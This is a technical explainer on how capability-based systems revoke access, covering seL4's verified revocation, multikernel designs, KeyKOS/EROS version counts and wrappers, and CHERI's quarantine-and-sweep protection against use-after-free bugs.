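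In Data61's specification, revoke deletes a capability's descendants one at a time and reports success only when none remain. This is the guarantee an owner wants, and it covers every program that received a copy. But the specification lets revoke delete the descendants in any order and stop for an interrupt after each deletion, so it doesn't promise that the revoke will finish by any particular time.

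Other proofs concern how far authority can spread. *Verified Protection Model of the seL4 Microkernel* (Elkaduwe, Klein and Elphinstone) models programs and objects as points in a graph and capabilities as arrows between them. It proves that one can work out from the starting arrangement whether a program could ever obtain a given kind of access, and that a supervisor can set up subsystems which authority can neither enter nor leave. *A Verified Shared Capability Model* (Boyton, 2009) extends this to programs that share a table of slots. In this model, two programs are connected if one can send capabilities to the other or if they share storage. No operation can connect two programs that were not already connected, directly or through a chain of others.

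Revoke is the easy case in these models because removing arrows cannot create a new connection. Both represent it as a series of single removals, and Boyton's leaves out the derivation tree. They show that a revoke never gives anyone more authority. The separate claim that it removes the right capabilities depends on the functional correctness proof.

The effort to link Boyton's model to the kernel exposed a revocation bug. In an early version of the specification, the kernel checked a thread's authority only when the thread began to send a capability to another. If an interrupt arrived during the transfer, somebody could revoke that authority before the transfer resumed, and the kernel would still complete it. The developers fixed the bug, which ordinary testing could easily miss because it appears only if the interrupt and the revoke arrive at the right moment.

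At publication, neither model was connected to the C code. The verification team later proved integrity for the code on 32-bit ARM processors, meaning that a program can change only what its capabilities, and those of the programs it cooperates with, allow. They also proved that authority stays within the limits set by a suitable access policy. They have since extended the proof of functional correctness to 64-bit RISC-V and x86 processors, but not every proof exists for every processor. Anyone relying on a proof should check their exact version and build settings against the seL4 Foundation's list of verified configurations.

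The proofs leave out some things that matter for revocation. They do not cover time, so the latency limits come from separate analyses. They assume that the hardware works correctly, and the original proof also assumed that the kernel correctly manages the processor's stored address translations. If the kernel left an old translation in place after a revoke, the spell checker might still be able to read the page. The proofs also cover only a kernel running on a single processor core, although seL4 can run on several, with one lock that keeps them from changing the kernel's records at the same time.

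### Revoking across several kernels

A single lock and a single tree are hard to use on machines with very many cores, or with cores that don't share memory. Barrelfish, a research system from ETH Zurich and Microsoft Research, runs a separate kernel on each core and has a capability system modelled on seL4's. SemperOS, which Matthias Hille and colleagues presented in 2019, gives each group of cores its own kernel. With several kernels, the records of one capability's descendants may be spread across them, and no kernel can reach all the descendants directly.

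This creates a race. Suppose the kernels for the spell checker and the dictionary each search their own records and delete what they find. If the spell checker's copy is on its way to the dictionary, it may arrive after the dictionary's kernel has finished searching. Both systems avoid this by working in two phases. The kernels first mark the capabilities to be deleted, and delete them only afterwards. A program cannot pass on a marked capability.

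Barrelfish and SemperOS differ in how they find a capability's descendants. Barrelfish has every core mark the descendants it holds, waits until all the cores are ready, and then has them delete what they marked. SemperOS extends the tree across kernels, linking each capability to its children elsewhere, so a kernel contacts only those that hold some of the descendants. This takes fewer messages when a capability has stayed within a few groups of cores. The time a revoke takes also depends on the shape of the tree. If programs have passed a capability along a chain that alternates between two kernels, each step has to wait for a message about the one before. If one program has given copies directly to many others, their kernels can work in parallel.

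## How do KeyKOS and EROS revoke without searching for copies?

KeyKOS and EROS, which have no equivalent of seL4's derivation tree, revoke access by changing the object that a capability refers to, or an intermediate object on the way to it. Every copy then fails the next time a program uses it, so the copies can stay where they are.

Key Logic's KeyKOS ran commercial applications on IBM mainframes from 1983, and Jonathan Shapiro and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania redesigned it as EROS in the 1990s. Hardy (1985) explains in *KeyKOS Architecture* that pages and nodes hold all of KeyKOS's state. A page holds 4,096 bytes of data. A node is a table with 16 slots, each for one capability, which KeyKOS calls a key. Even a running program is a structure of nodes.

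Both systems are persistent. Every few minutes the kernel saves a checkpoint of all pages and nodes to disk, and after a crash every program resumes from the latest one. Searching for copies of a capability is therefore unattractive, because a copy can lie unused on disk for years, and the kernel would have to read back every node that might contain one.

### Destroying an object

Every page and node has an allocation count, a version number that goes up when somebody frees the object. *Consistency Management in the EROS Kernel* (Shapiro, Farber and Smith, 1996) describes how EROS stores a capability in four 32-bit words, which hold its type, the object's 48-bit identifier, a 48-bit copy of the object's count and a little extra data. The capability works only while its count matches the object's.

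Suppose that the text of letter.txt is in page 5000, whose count is 12.

1. The editor, the spell checker, the dictionary and the printing program all hold capabilities for page 5000 with count 12.
2. The editor returns the page to its space bank, the object that supplies storage. The page's count goes up to 13.
3. The bank fills the page with zeros and later gives it to a mail program, whose capability has count 13.
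4. The dictionary tries its old capability. The kernel finds 12 in the capability and 13 on the page, so it refuses the request and replaces the capability with an empty one.

Step 2 takes the same time however many copies exist. The kernel also doesn't need to check a capability when a program copies it, because a copy of a stale capability is stale too, and the kernel will detect that when a program tries to use it.

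Destroying the page ends access for every program at once, including programs the editor has no record of. The editor loses the page too, so destroying an object is useful for revocation only when no program should have it any more.

Both systems use a similar count to limit replies. When one program calls another, the kernel gives the called program a "resume" capability that lets it reply once. In lecture slides on EROS, Shapiro (2004) explains that this capability contains the caller's call count, which goes up with every call. A called program that keeps an old resume capability therefore cannot use it to interfere with a later call.

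A count has a limited number of bits, so it eventually starts again from zero. An old capability might then match again and give access to whatever the page now holds. Northup (2006) calculated how long this would take in *unmap() guaranteed to succeed?*, a message to a mailing list for L4 developers. In the original KeyKOS, which had a 16-bit count and a checkpoint every five minutes, the worst case was just over seven months. With 24 bits and a checkpoint every minute, it would be almost 32 years. Both figures are consistent with the count increasing once per checkpoint. The 48-bit count in EROS lasts much longer. Even a program that could destroy and recreate the same object a million times a second would need almost nine years to use it up.

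Before a count ran out, the system would have to search the disk and remove stale capabilities. The design therefore postpones the search for copies, possibly for longer than anyone will use the machine. Northup knew of clean-up designs, some of which could run in stages while the system was in use, but nobody had ever needed to implement one.

### Capabilities in active use

Looking up an object by its identifier on every use would be slow, so the EROS kernel converts a capability the first time a program uses it. In the 1996 design, the kernel finds the object in memory, or reads it in from disk, and gives it an entry in an object table. It then replaces part of the identifier in the capability with a pointer to that entry, which in turn points to the object. A capability in this form is called prepared.

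The table lets the kernel disable all prepared capabilities for an object without finding them. When the object is destroyed, the kernel writes a special value into its table entry, and the object gets a new entry for its next owner. If a program then uses an old prepared capability, the kernel finds the special value and empties the capability without reading the object from disk to compare counts. A low-priority background task later clears the remaining capabilities that point to dead entries, so the kernel can reuse those entries.

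EROS seems to have changed this design later. *Why kernel REVOCABLE COPY is difficult* (Shapiro, 2005) says that copying a capability in EROS involves updating some linked lists, which suggests the kernel had started to track copies in memory. Shapiro planned to drop this step in Coyotos, the intended successor to EROS.

Marcus Brinkmann, a developer of the GNU Hurd operating system who had started the 2006 discussion, asked whether a hostile program could slow down the whole system by creating and destroying objects until the table was full, forcing early checkpoints. Northup had pointed out that very few programs hold a capability that lets them order a checkpoint, but Brinkmann replied that a program might not need one if it could fill the table. The discussion ended without an answer.

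Neither the count nor the object table stops a program that has mapped a page from reading it with ordinary load instructions. The processor gets the page's location from page-table entries, which the kernel built earlier from the program's capabilities. When somebody destroys the page, the kernel has to find and remove those entries.

Northup explained that KeyKOS and EROS keep a hash table, called the depends table, that records which page-table entries came from which object. Revocation therefore does involve a search for copies, but only for page-table entries, and the search has a fixed limit. Each bucket of the EROS hash table has room for 33 ranges of entries. If the kernel needs to add a range to a full bucket, it discards an existing mapping, which the program that loses it can recover through a page fault. A hostile program could fill buckets deliberately to slow others down. In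 KeyKOS and EROS, this overflow also formed part of a channel through which programs could communicate. Two successor systems, Coyotos and CapROS, corrected this.

### Cutting off one holder

The owner can end one program's access without losing the object by placing an intermediate object between the program and the object, then later destroying the intermediate. *Security in KeyKOS* (Rajunas, Hardy and colleagues) calls this "only slightly more expensive" than destroying the object itself.

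In EROS, the intermediate object for messages is a wrapper, which *Wrapper design patterns* (Shapiro, 2005) describes as a node that contains a capability for the target program and one word of data. When a program sends a message to the wrapper, the kernel forwards it to the target and can insert the data word to identify the wrapper to the target. As with Redell's links, a program that holds only a wrapper capability cannot read the node, so it cannot take out the capability for the target.

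In the running example, the file server would make one wrapper for each grant and use the data word to identify letter.txt:

```
W1   node 810, count 4   held by the spell checker and the dictionary
W2   node 811, count 9   held by the printing program and the dictionary

Both forward to the file server with the data word for letter.txt.
```

The file server keeps ordinary capabilities for the two nodes. If the editor asks it to end the spell checker's access, the server returns node 810 to its space bank. The node's count goes up to 5, and every capability for W1 stops working, including the dictionary's copy. The dictionary keeps the access it got from the printing program, because W2 is unaffected. So destroying a forwarding object uses the same mechanism as destroying a page, and is just as quick however many copies exist.

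The server could also leave the node in place and change what is in W1, for instance by replacing the data word with one for an older version of the file. The spell checker would keep the same capability and would not have to take part in the change.

Wrappers need as much planning as seL4 badges, because programs that share a wrapper can only lose access together. If the server gives a program a direct capability, destroying wrappers does not remove that program's access.

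Revocation is harder for an intermediary, such as a spell checker that lends the dictionary its access and needs to take it back later. According to Shapiro, EROS in 2005 no longer let a program put a second wrapper in front of W1, although earlier versions had allowed nested wrappers to a limited depth. The spell checker could ask the file server for a new wrapper. Otherwise it would have to forward the dictionary's requests itself, so an additional program would run for every request.

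### Forwarding for shared memory

A wrapper can only forward messages, but KeyKOS programs can get much the same effect for memory because each address space is a tree, with nodes as the branches and pages as the leaves. The kernel follows this tree to work out page-table entries.

To share the page that holds letter.txt, the editor can allocate a new node, put the page's capability into it and give the spell checker a segment capability for the node. According to Rajunas and colleagues, a segment capability allows access to the pages below the node but not to the capabilities in its slots. The spell checker attaches the segment to its own address space and reads the text with ordinary load instructions. The printing program gets a separate node that leads to the same page.

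If the editor then empties the slot in the spell checker's node, the spell checker loses the page. The dictionary loses it too if the spell checker has passed it the segment capability. Hardy states that such a change takes effect immediately in every address space that includes the node. The printing program can still read the page.

This is a clear advantage over current seL4, where the editor would have to give each program its own duplicate of the text to do the same. It also avoids the slowdown that Redell expected from a caretaker for memory, because once the kernel has filled in the page-table entries, the processor reads the page directly without going through the extra node.

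### If the recipient obtains a direct capability

A forwarding object controls only the access that goes through it. A message in KeyKOS can carry several capabilities as well as data, and a simple forwarder passes them on unchanged. Suppose the spell checker asks the file server for a backup of letter.txt, and the server replies with a direct capability for the backup. Destroying W1 afterwards ends the spell checker's access to letter.txt but not to the backup. The spell checker might also receive a direct capability from another program.

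Rajunas and colleagues acknowledge that if programs can exchange capabilities, the owner cannot be sure of cutting the connection. The owner generally has to prevent the exchange, although in some cases it is enough to add another intermediary that monitors it.

KeyKOS can prevent the exchange by confining a program from the start. An object called a factory creates programs and can certify which capabilities for the outside world they start with. If a client accepts all of them, it can rely on the new program starting without a capability for passing the client's data to anyone else. The certificate doesn't cover covert channels. Rajunas and colleagues accept that a program could in theory pick up signals through timing, for example by measuring whether a shared page is already in memory. Such a signal can carry information but not a capability. EROS has a similar object, the constructor.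 Shapiro, Smith and Farber, in presenting EROS, combine confinement with a reference monitor, a trusted program at the boundary that interprets what passes through and inserts forwarding objects where needed. The monitor could then put the backup file behind its own wrapper before the spell checker received it.

### Destroying a space bank

Every page and node comes from a space bank. A program can create a smaller bank that draws on a larger one and has its own storage limit. Hardy lists an operation that takes back everything a bank has ever supplied. Shapiro (2005) points out in *Revocation terminology* that this also disables every capability for that storage.

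A supervisor can use this to remove a whole program. It creates a bank for the spell checker and builds the program from that bank's pages and nodes. Destroying the bank removes the spell checker's memory and the nodes that make up the running program, so the program stops. This resembles revoking an untyped region in seL4. The work should depend on how many objects the bank supplied, since each has its own count, not on how many capabilities for them exist.

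Destroying the bank removes the spell checker's nodes and, with them, its own capability for W1. But the copy it passed to the dictionary is in a node from a different bank, so that copy still leads to letter.txt. To revoke that access too, the supervisor can let the file server allocate W1's node from the spell checker's bank. Destroying the bank then removes both the program and the grant.

Banks also follow a rule that Shapiro considered fundamental to EROS, that whoever provides storage must be able to take it back. This is a problem for a server that keeps its records in storage provided by a client, because the client can destroy them in the middle of a request. Shapiro wrote that when such conflicts come up, the wrong party is usually providing the storage.

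A single program implements all the space banks in EROS. Each bank capability is a wrapper that leads to this program, with a data word that points to one bank's record. The program can therefore destroy one bank without affecting the others.

### What indirection costs

Checking a count through the object table takes one extra memory access. Shapiro, Farber and Smith accepted this because using a capability already involves a switch into the kernel, which takes far longer. They expected the extra access to add negligible time on most processors.

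Each separate grant needs its own forwarding object, or wrapper. An EROS node has 16 slots of 16 bytes, so a wrapper takes at least 256 bytes, while a copy in seL4 on a 32-bit machine needs one 16-byte slot. To set up the wrapper, the grantor also has to exchange several messages with its space bank and the kernel. Shapiro called this the main problem with the design, but thought it tolerable because programs rarely needed one.

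The overhead per request depends on what forwards it. With a wrapper, the kernel redirects the message itself, while an ordinary program in the same position has to run each time. In KeyKOS, passing control from one program to another took about 200 IBM 370 instructions, so a forwarding program would add about 400 in total to a request and its reply.

In 1999, Shapiro, Smith and Farber measured EROS against Linux 2.2.5 on a 400 MHz Pentium II with 512 KB of cache and 192 MB of memory.

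| Operation | EROS | Linux |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial system call | 1.6 µs | 0.7 µs |
| Context switch | 1.19 µs | 1.26 µs |
| Page fault | 3.67 µs | 67 µs |
| Growing the heap | 20.42 µs | 31.74 µs |
| Creating a process | 0.664 ms | 1.92 ms |
| Pipe latency | 5.66 µs | 8.34 µs |

The Linux figure for page faults comes from kernel 2.0.34 because version 2.2 had a temporary problem with page faults. Sending a message took 640 processor cycles in EROS, compared with 454 in L4, a family of small kernels that includes seL4. At 400 MHz, 640 cycles is 1.6 microseconds, so an ordinary forwarding program would add about 3.2 microseconds to a request and its reply, plus its own processing time.

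*EROS* (Shapiro, Smith and Farber, 1999), the paper behind the presentation, concludes that the system's basic operations generally perform about as well as similar ones in conventional systems. In *Benchmarks* (McVoy, 2022), Larry McVoy, who created the lmbench benchmarks that inspired these tests, accuses the paper of copying his tests to get around the rules for reporting their results, and says it should never have been published. His complaint is a reason not to rely too heavily on the comparison with Linux. The tests make it plausible that a system built on capabilities can be fast, but none of them measures revocation, so the time to create a wrapper, send a request through it or destroy it remains unknown.

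### Should the kernel make every grant revocable?

In October 2005, developers of the GNU Hurd were considering which kernel to build on, and the candidates included Coyotos and L4.sec, a new version of L4 that researchers in Dresden were designing. In L4.sec, a sender passed on a capability by calling map. It could later call unmap to withdraw the capability from the receiver and from everyone who had got it through the receiver. EROS and Coyotos gave the receiver an equal copy. To be able to revoke it later, the sender had to insert a forwarding object.

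In *Comparing "copy" and "map/unmap"* (Shapiro, 2005), the main objection to map is that the receiver remains dependent on every program that passed the capability along. Any of these programs can revoke the capability, and the receiver may also lose it if one of them exits. To get a lasting capability, the receiver has to exchange its own for an equivalent one from a trusted server, which takes at least three messages. The server must also have room for every capability in the system, so a hostile program might fill it up.

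Shapiro admitted to having a very strong view. His case depends largely on the claim, drawn from experience with KeyKOS and EROS, that programs seldom need revocable grants. Apart from servers that manage many objects, such as the space bank, he could recall only one use of wrappers for revocation or control of messages, a security monitor for KeyNIX, a UNIX system on KeyKOS. The monitor allowed messages to a more secret level but no replies from it. He offered no counts and accepted that the Hurd might be different.

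The L4 designers thought the difference was smaller than Shapiro suggested. Espen Skoglund argued that an equal copy helps only if the sender's own capability is secure. If somebody the receiver distrusts can revoke the sender's capability, they can revoke the copy too. Shapiro (2005) agreed, but replied that revocable grants cause trouble even when nobody is suspicious. To predict whether a capability will still work, a programmer has to consider every program that could revoke it, and neither knows nor controls how most of them behave.

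Skoglund also said L4 could add a copy operation in a few lines of code. Bernhard Kauer (2005), who worked on L4.sec, estimated about 30 lines. He believed people could build systems without a copy operation, and that it would be easy to add if he was wrong.

Matthieu Lemerre (2005), who was working on the Hurd, defended unmap, arguing that it would be faster than a wrapper if revocation became common, provided that L4 could solve its storage problems. L4 also had a grant operation, which transferred a capability completely, so an intermediary that didn't need to keep control could hand the capability over and exit.

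The storage problems arose because a kernel that can revoke a grant has to store a record of it. L4 kept these records in kernel memory, so programs that made enough grants could exhaust it for everyone. In EROS, the grantor allocated the node for each wrapper from its own space bank. In seL4, a program that wants a copy has to supply the slot that holds the record. Shapiro's objection about memory was a good one against the L4 of 2005, but it doesn't apply to seL4.

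Brinkmann (2005) mostly agreed with Shapiro and thought that a kernel with copying could provide efficient forwarding objects. He had tried the opposite design for the Hurd, building copying on top of revocable grants, and came to see it as a demonstration of how much overhead that added. In a reply on L4's memory managers, Shapiro (2005) conceded to Skoglund that EROS also makes programs depend on a hierarchy, that of its space banks, and that he had to explain why this hierarchy was better than L4's.

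In the 2006 discussion, Brinkmann described an unmap that keeps stopping for other work while a hostile program creates new mappings as fast as the kernel removes the old ones. Marcus Völp, one of the Dresden researchers, confirmed that L4.sec had no upper limit on how long an unmap could take. Fiasco, another L4 kernel, limited the time by locking all the records for a page until the unmap finished, although the limit could be very large. Destroying a wrapper avoids this race because a copy made during the operation contains the same outdated count as all the others.

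The designers also disagreed about whether a program can share the right to revoke. *Summary comparison table* (Shapiro, 2005) lists this as possible in EROS and impossible in L4. Brinkmann suggested that a program in L4 could make a revocable grant from its own copy and then hand that copy to somebody else. Shapiro (2005) replied that this transfers the right but doesn't share it, since the first program no longer has it. To share it, L4 would need a capability for the record of the grant, which he thought would require a substantial redesign.

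In EROS, the wrapper's node is such a record, and its owner can give a supervisor a copy of the node's capability. But that capability also lets the supervisor extract whatever the wrapper contains, including the direct capability for the file server. A safer approach would be to allocate the wrapper from a small bank of its own and give the supervisor a capability for that bank. The supervisor could then destroy the wrapper but not open it. In seL4, two programs can share the right to revoke if both have a capability for the table that holds the original, but each can then also copy or delete the other capabilities in that table.

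## How does CHERI find and disable pointers to freed memory?

In CHERI, programs use capabilities as pointers for every memory access. These capabilities point directly to memory, so after memory is freed, the system has to search for any that still point to it.

So far, CHERI systems have mainly used this search to stop programs from using old pointers to reach memory they have freed, a common source of security holes in C and C++. This is a narrower purpose than that of revocation in seL4 or EROS.

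### A pointer with bounds, permissions and a tag

On a 64-bit processor, a CHERI capability takes 128 bits, twice as many as an ordinary pointer. *CHERIvoke* (Xia, Woodruff and colleagues, 2019) describes a layout in which 64 bits hold the address, 46 hold the compressed bounds and 15 hold the permissions. The bounds are the lowest and highest addresses that the program may reach through the pointer. The permissions determine whether the program may read, write or execute the memory within those bounds. The validity tag is one more bit outside these 128.

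A program can make one capability from another, but the new one never has more authority. The processor's instructions can narrow the bounds, drop permissions or clear the tag, but none can do the reverse. When the processor starts, its registers hold capabilities for all of memory, and every later capability descends from these.

Programs get most of their working memory from an allocator, library code that hands out blocks through the C function malloc and takes them back through free. The memory it manages is called the heap. When the spell checker asks for 64 bytes, a CHERI allocator returns a capability with bounds around those 64 bytes, so an arithmetic mistake cannot let the program read or write the next block.

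Bounds don't help once the program has freed the block, because an old pointer to it still has its bounds and its tag. Xia and colleagues illustrate the danger with a C++ object that contains a pointer to a table of functions. The program frees the object, and the allocator reuses the memory for data an attacker sent over the network. If the program then deletes the object again by mistake, it reads the table pointer from the attacker's data and jumps to an address the attacker chose.

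Programmers usually call this a use-after-free bug, a term that covers any access through an old pointer to freed memory. More precisely, it is a use-after-reallocation bug, because the attack works only after the allocator has given the memory to a new owner. CHERI's guarantees depend on the difference between the two.

### Why revoking means searching

Many earlier capability machines looked up each access in a protected table, so the system could revoke a capability by changing one entry. *Cornucopia* (Filardo, Gutstein and colleagues) explains that CHERI avoids such tables because programs use capabilities far more often than they revoke them, so most of the lookups would be wasted. The trade-off, according to *Scaling CHERI Use After Free Protection to Millions of Allocations* (Nyman and Gülmez, 2026), is that the system has to know where a capability is in memory to revoke it.

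On an ordinary processor, a pointer looks like any other number, so this search may mistake data for a pointer or miss a pointer that the program has stored in a disguised form. CHERI's tags make the search exact, because a program cannot disguise a capability without losing its tag.

The search must also identify which capabilities refer to the freed block. CHERI doesn't record which capability was derived from which, but the search can use their bounds instead. Bounds can only shrink, and no instruction can join two capabilities into one, so every capability derived from the block's original pointer must have its lower bound inside the block. seL4 similarly uses addresses to recognise objects made from a region of untyped memory.

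Two programs' copies of a pointer can have identical bounds, and the search treats them alike. It revokes all the pointers to a block together, which makes it harder to withdraw shared memory from only one program.

### The life of a freed block

Suppose that the spell checker has put some text from letter.txt into a 64-byte buffer at addresses 0x4000 to 0x403F (in hexadecimal, where 0x40 is 64). When it frees the buffer, three pointers to it remain:

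| Pointer | Where it is | Bounds | Current address |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | In memory, at 0x9010 | 0x4000–0x403F | 0x4040 |
| B | In a register of a second thread | 0x4020–0x402F | 0x4020 |
| C | In the kernel's list of events | 0x4000–0x403F | 0x4000 |

The program has moved A just past the end of the buffer, as C programs often do when they loop over an array. It has narrowed B's bounds to 16 bytes. It has given C to the kernel with a request for notification of an event, so that the kernel can return C with the notification.

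In CheriBSD, a version of the FreeBSD operating system for CHERI processors, the buffer then goes through these steps:

1. The allocator checks that the pointer it received from free has a tag and refers to the start of a block in use. It puts the buffer in quarantine, so that no later request can receive it yet.
2. The allocator marks the buffer in a bitmap that the kernel can read. Each bit stands for 16 bytes, the size of one capability, so the allocator sets four bits, numbers 1024 to 1027. (Dividing 0x4000 by 16 gives 1024.)
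3. The program carries on and frees other blocks. When the quarantine reaches a chosen size, such as a quarter of the heap, the allocator asks the kernel for a revocation sweep.
4. The kernel examines the program's capabilities in memory, in registers and in its own records. It divides each one's lower bound by 16 and checks that bit. A and C lead to bit 1024 and B leads to bit 1026. All of these are set, so the kernel clears the three tags.
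5. The allocator clears the four bits and takes the buffer out of quarantine.
6. A later call to malloc can receive the buffer, with a new capability. The allocator should fill the buffer with zeros first.

If the second thread now tries to read through B, the processor raises an exception. B still contains its old address as a number but can no longer be used as a pointer.

The kernel checks the lower bound because the current address can lie outside the buffer. A's current address, 0x4040, corresponds to bit 1028, which belongs to the next block. If that block is still in use, the bit is clear, and a sweep that checked the current address would leave A valid. The lower bound stays within the buffer as long as the capability is valid. Researchers have formally proved this property for Morello, Arm's prototype CHERI processor, but the proof covers the processor's design, not the software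 that carries out the sweep.

Sweeping after every free would be far too slow, so freed blocks wait in a quarantine. One sweep can then deal with any number of them, wherever they are in the heap. A larger quarantine means fewer sweeps but leaves more memory idle.

The allocator needs its own capabilities for the heap, including the blocks in quarantine, and the sweep must not revoke them. In Cornucopia, these capabilities carry a permission that marks them for the kernel to skip. The allocator removes this permission from every pointer it hands out.

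The kernel can also skip pages that contain no capabilities, because CHERI processors can detect when a program first stores one in a page. Xia and colleagues found pointers in 95% of the pages of the network simulator omnetpp, but in almost none of the pages of the compression program bzip2. To skip memory within a page, they proposed a new instruction that reads only the tags for a short stretch of memory, so that the processor fetches the contents only if they include a capability.

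### From a model to a working system

CHERIvoke introduced the quarantine, the bitmap and the sweep, but only as a feasibility study. The only CHERI processors at the time were slow prototypes on reprogrammable chips, so Xia and colleagues estimated the overhead on a 2.9 GHz Intel processor. Since that processor has no tags, they treated any 64-bit value that could be a valid address as a pointer.

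Their modified allocator kept a real quarantine but recorded when each sweep was due instead of running it. They saved ten images of each program's memory at those points, timed sweeps over the images, and multiplied the average time by the number of sweeps the program would have needed. The estimated slowdown averaged 4.7%, which made the method look worth building. But they modelled only pointers in the program's own memory, such as A, and would have missed B and C. They also assumed that the program would stop during each sweep.

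Cornucopia, from 2020, was a working system on a CHERI prototype. Filardo and colleagues put the sweep in the CheriBSD kernel because it must change capabilities anywhere in the program, including in registers and kernel records. The kernel keeps some pointers only while it carries out a system call, such as a read. Cornucopia holds the program's threads at the entrance to the kernel, so no such call is in progress when it checks the registers. Pointers that the kernel keeps for longer, like C, need separate code for each part of the kernel that stores them. If the kernel was going to use such a pointer for a delayed read or write, Cornucopia also cancels the request.

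To shorten the pause, Cornucopia does most of the sweep while the program runs. The program can therefore copy a pointer into memory that the kernel has already scanned. Suppose the kernel has scanned the page that contains 0x5010 but has not reached 0x9010. If the program copies A from 0x9010 to 0x5010, the kernel will later clear the tag at 0x9010 but miss the copy.

Cornucopia therefore works in two phases:

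1. The kernel scans pages while the program runs. Each page it has finished is set to trap if the program stores a capability there. When this happens, the kernel notes that the page needs another visit and lets the store go ahead.
2. The kernel stops all the program's threads. It checks their registers and the pointers in its own records, and scans again every page that received a capability during the first phase.

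After the pause, no pointer to the quarantined blocks is left. But a busy program stores capabilities in many pages, and the kernel has to scan those pages again while the program is stopped, even though nearly all the capabilities are harmless. On the slow prototype, the pause could last for seconds in programs that used a lot of memory. An extra pass before the pause shortened it only slightly.

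### How a load barrier removes most of the pause

*Cornucopia Reloaded* (Filardo, Gutstein et al., 2024) solves this by tracking where the program loads capabilities instead of where it stores them. A program must load a pointer into a register before copying it, so if the kernel checks every pointer before it reaches a register, the program has no stale pointers to copy.

Revocation uses a load barrier, a hardware check on loading capabilities from a page. Morello stores a "generation" bit for every page and another in each processor core. These bits all match between sweeps. When a page's bit differs from the core's, the processor traps if a program tries to load a valid capability from that page. Loading ordinary data doesn't cause a trap.

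For the buffer in the example, a sweep works as follows:

1. The kernel stops the program's threads and flips the generation bit in the cores they use. It doesn't change the bits for the pages, so every page now disagrees with the cores.
2. With the threads still stopped, the kernel checks their registers and its own records. It clears the tags of B and C, and then lets the threads continue.
3. A thread tries to load A from 0x9010 and traps. The kernel scans the whole page, clears A's tag, and updates the page's generation bit so that it agrees with the cores.
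4. The thread repeats the load and gets A without its tag. It can go on running, but it cannot use A to reach the buffer.
5. Meanwhile, a background thread scans the pages that the program has not touched. When it has finished, all the bits agree again.

If the program copies a valid pointer to a page during step 5, the kernel doesn't need to scan that page again, because it checked the pointer before the program could load it. The kernel therefore needs to scan each page only once per sweep, which removes the long pause at the end.

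The program still pauses briefly at the beginning, while the kernel checks registers and the pointers in its own records. This doesn't involve scanning the heap, so the pause can be short even for a program with a lot of memory. On Morello, it usually lasted tens of microseconds for single-threaded programs, but it can take longer if the kernel has to finish or abort a system call first. The program's threads also do some of the scanning in step 3, but this work is spread out over the sweep.

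A simpler barrier would use a flag on each page to forbid capability loads, but the kernel would have to set the flag on every page at the start of a sweep and clear it later. With generation bits, the kernel gets the same effect as setting all the flags by flipping one bit in each core, and it updates each page only once.

Filardo and colleagues took the idea of a load barrier from garbage collectors, which also have to find every pointer while a program runs. But a garbage collector follows pointers to find which blocks the program can no longer reach, so a forgotten pointer keeps its block in memory. Under CHERI, the program decides when to free a block, and the sweep then disables any remaining pointers to it.

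### When is it safe to reuse a block?

While a sweep runs in the background, the allocator needs a way to learn when it can reuse a freed block. Waiting for the current sweep to end isn't enough, because if the program frees a block partway through, the kernel may already have checked a pointer to that block and left it valid while the block's bits in the bitmap were still clear.

The kernel therefore publishes an epoch counter. It starts at zero and goes up by one just before each sweep and again afterwards, so it is odd while a sweep is running and even otherwise. The allocator marks a block in the bitmap, reads the counter, and keeps the block in quarantine until a whole sweep has started and finished.

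- If the counter is 4, no sweep is running. The next one raises it to 5 and then to 6. The allocator can reuse the block once the counter reaches 6.
- If the counter is 5, a sweep is already running and may have missed some pointers. It ends at 6, and the next sweep runs from 7 to 8. The allocator has to wait for 8.

So the allocator waits for the counter to increase by two if it was even and by three if it was odd. The CheriBSD tutorial *Heap temporal memory safety* mentions only an increase of two, which would be too short a wait for a block freed during a sweep.

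With the counter, the program rarely has to wait for a sweep. In the allocator that Filardo and colleagues tested, newly freed blocks went into a second quarantine while the kernel found and disabled pointers to blocks in the first. The program had to wait only if the second quarantine also grew too large before the sweep ended. Several allocators in one program can read the same counter, and a sweep that one of them requests also serves the others.

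### CHERIoT checks every pointer as it loads

The load barrier relies on page tables, which small embedded processors usually lack. CHERIoT is a version of CHERI for such processors, with 32-bit addresses and capabilities of 64 bits plus a tag. Amar, Chisnall and colleagues (*CHERIoT*, 2023) wanted each operation to take a predictable amount of time, and page-table lookups can cause delays that are hard to predict.

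CHERIoT also has a bitmap, with one bit for every 8 bytes of heap, which adds about 1.6% to the heap's memory use. But the processor itself reads this bitmap, which is in fast memory close to it. Whenever a program loads a capability, the processor works out the capability's lower bound and checks the bit for that address. If the bit is set, the processor clears the capability's tag before it reaches the register. This doesn't cause a trap or involve the kernel. In a typical five-stage processor design, the check fits into steps that the load goes through anyway, so it need not delay the load.

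The check takes effect as soon as the allocator sets the bits during free. If the spell checker's buffer were on a CHERIoT device, pointer A would still have its tag in memory, but any program that loaded the pointer would receive it without the tag.

A stale pointer already in a register has not gone through this check. On a single core, however, only one thread runs at a time, and the other threads' registers are saved in memory. Their capabilities should be checked when the processor loads them again. The allocator is isolated from the program that calls free, so the caller's registers should also be covered if the system saves and reloads them around the call.

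CHERIoT still needs a sweep, because the allocator has to clear the bits before it can reuse the block. If A still had its tag in memory then, it would work again and point to the new owner's data. The allocator therefore keeps the block in quarantine until a sweep has cleared the tags of all stale pointers in memory. As in CheriBSD, an epoch counter shows when a sweep has started and finished.

The sweep is a loop that loads each capability and stores it back, and the check on loading disables any that point to freed memory. Software can run this loop in small batches, with interrupts off during each batch. CHERIoT can also use a hardware scanner that works whenever the main program isn't using memory. Amar and colleagues note that embedded programs typically leave more than half of the processor's cycles free for sweeping.

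The scanner runs alongside the program, so the program may write a new value to an address after the scanner has loaded a stale pointer from it but before the scanner stores the pointer back. The scanner would then overwrite the new value. To prevent this, the hardware compares the address of each store by the program with the addresses the scanner is working on, and the scanner reloads the word if they match.

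### What exactly is guaranteed?

All these designs prevent use-after-reallocation on the heap. By the time a new owner receives a block, no old pointer can reach it. The designs differ in what an old pointer can do before then. The table covers the first sweep that starts after the program frees the block.

| Design | Before the sweep | During the sweep | After reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHERIvoke | Old pointers work | The program is stopped | They fail |
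| Cornucopia | Old pointers work | Some may work until the final pause | They fail |
| Reloaded | Old pointers work | They fail once the opening pause is over | They fail |
| CHERIoT | They fail | They fail | They fail |

Reloaded guarantees only that old pointers to blocks in quarantine when a sweep begins are gone from memory by the time it ends. However, its barrier keeps the program from using those pointers after the sweep's opening pause. If the program frees a block during a sweep, old pointers to it may work until the next sweep begins. That can be a long time if the program frees little memory, because the quarantine fills slowly.

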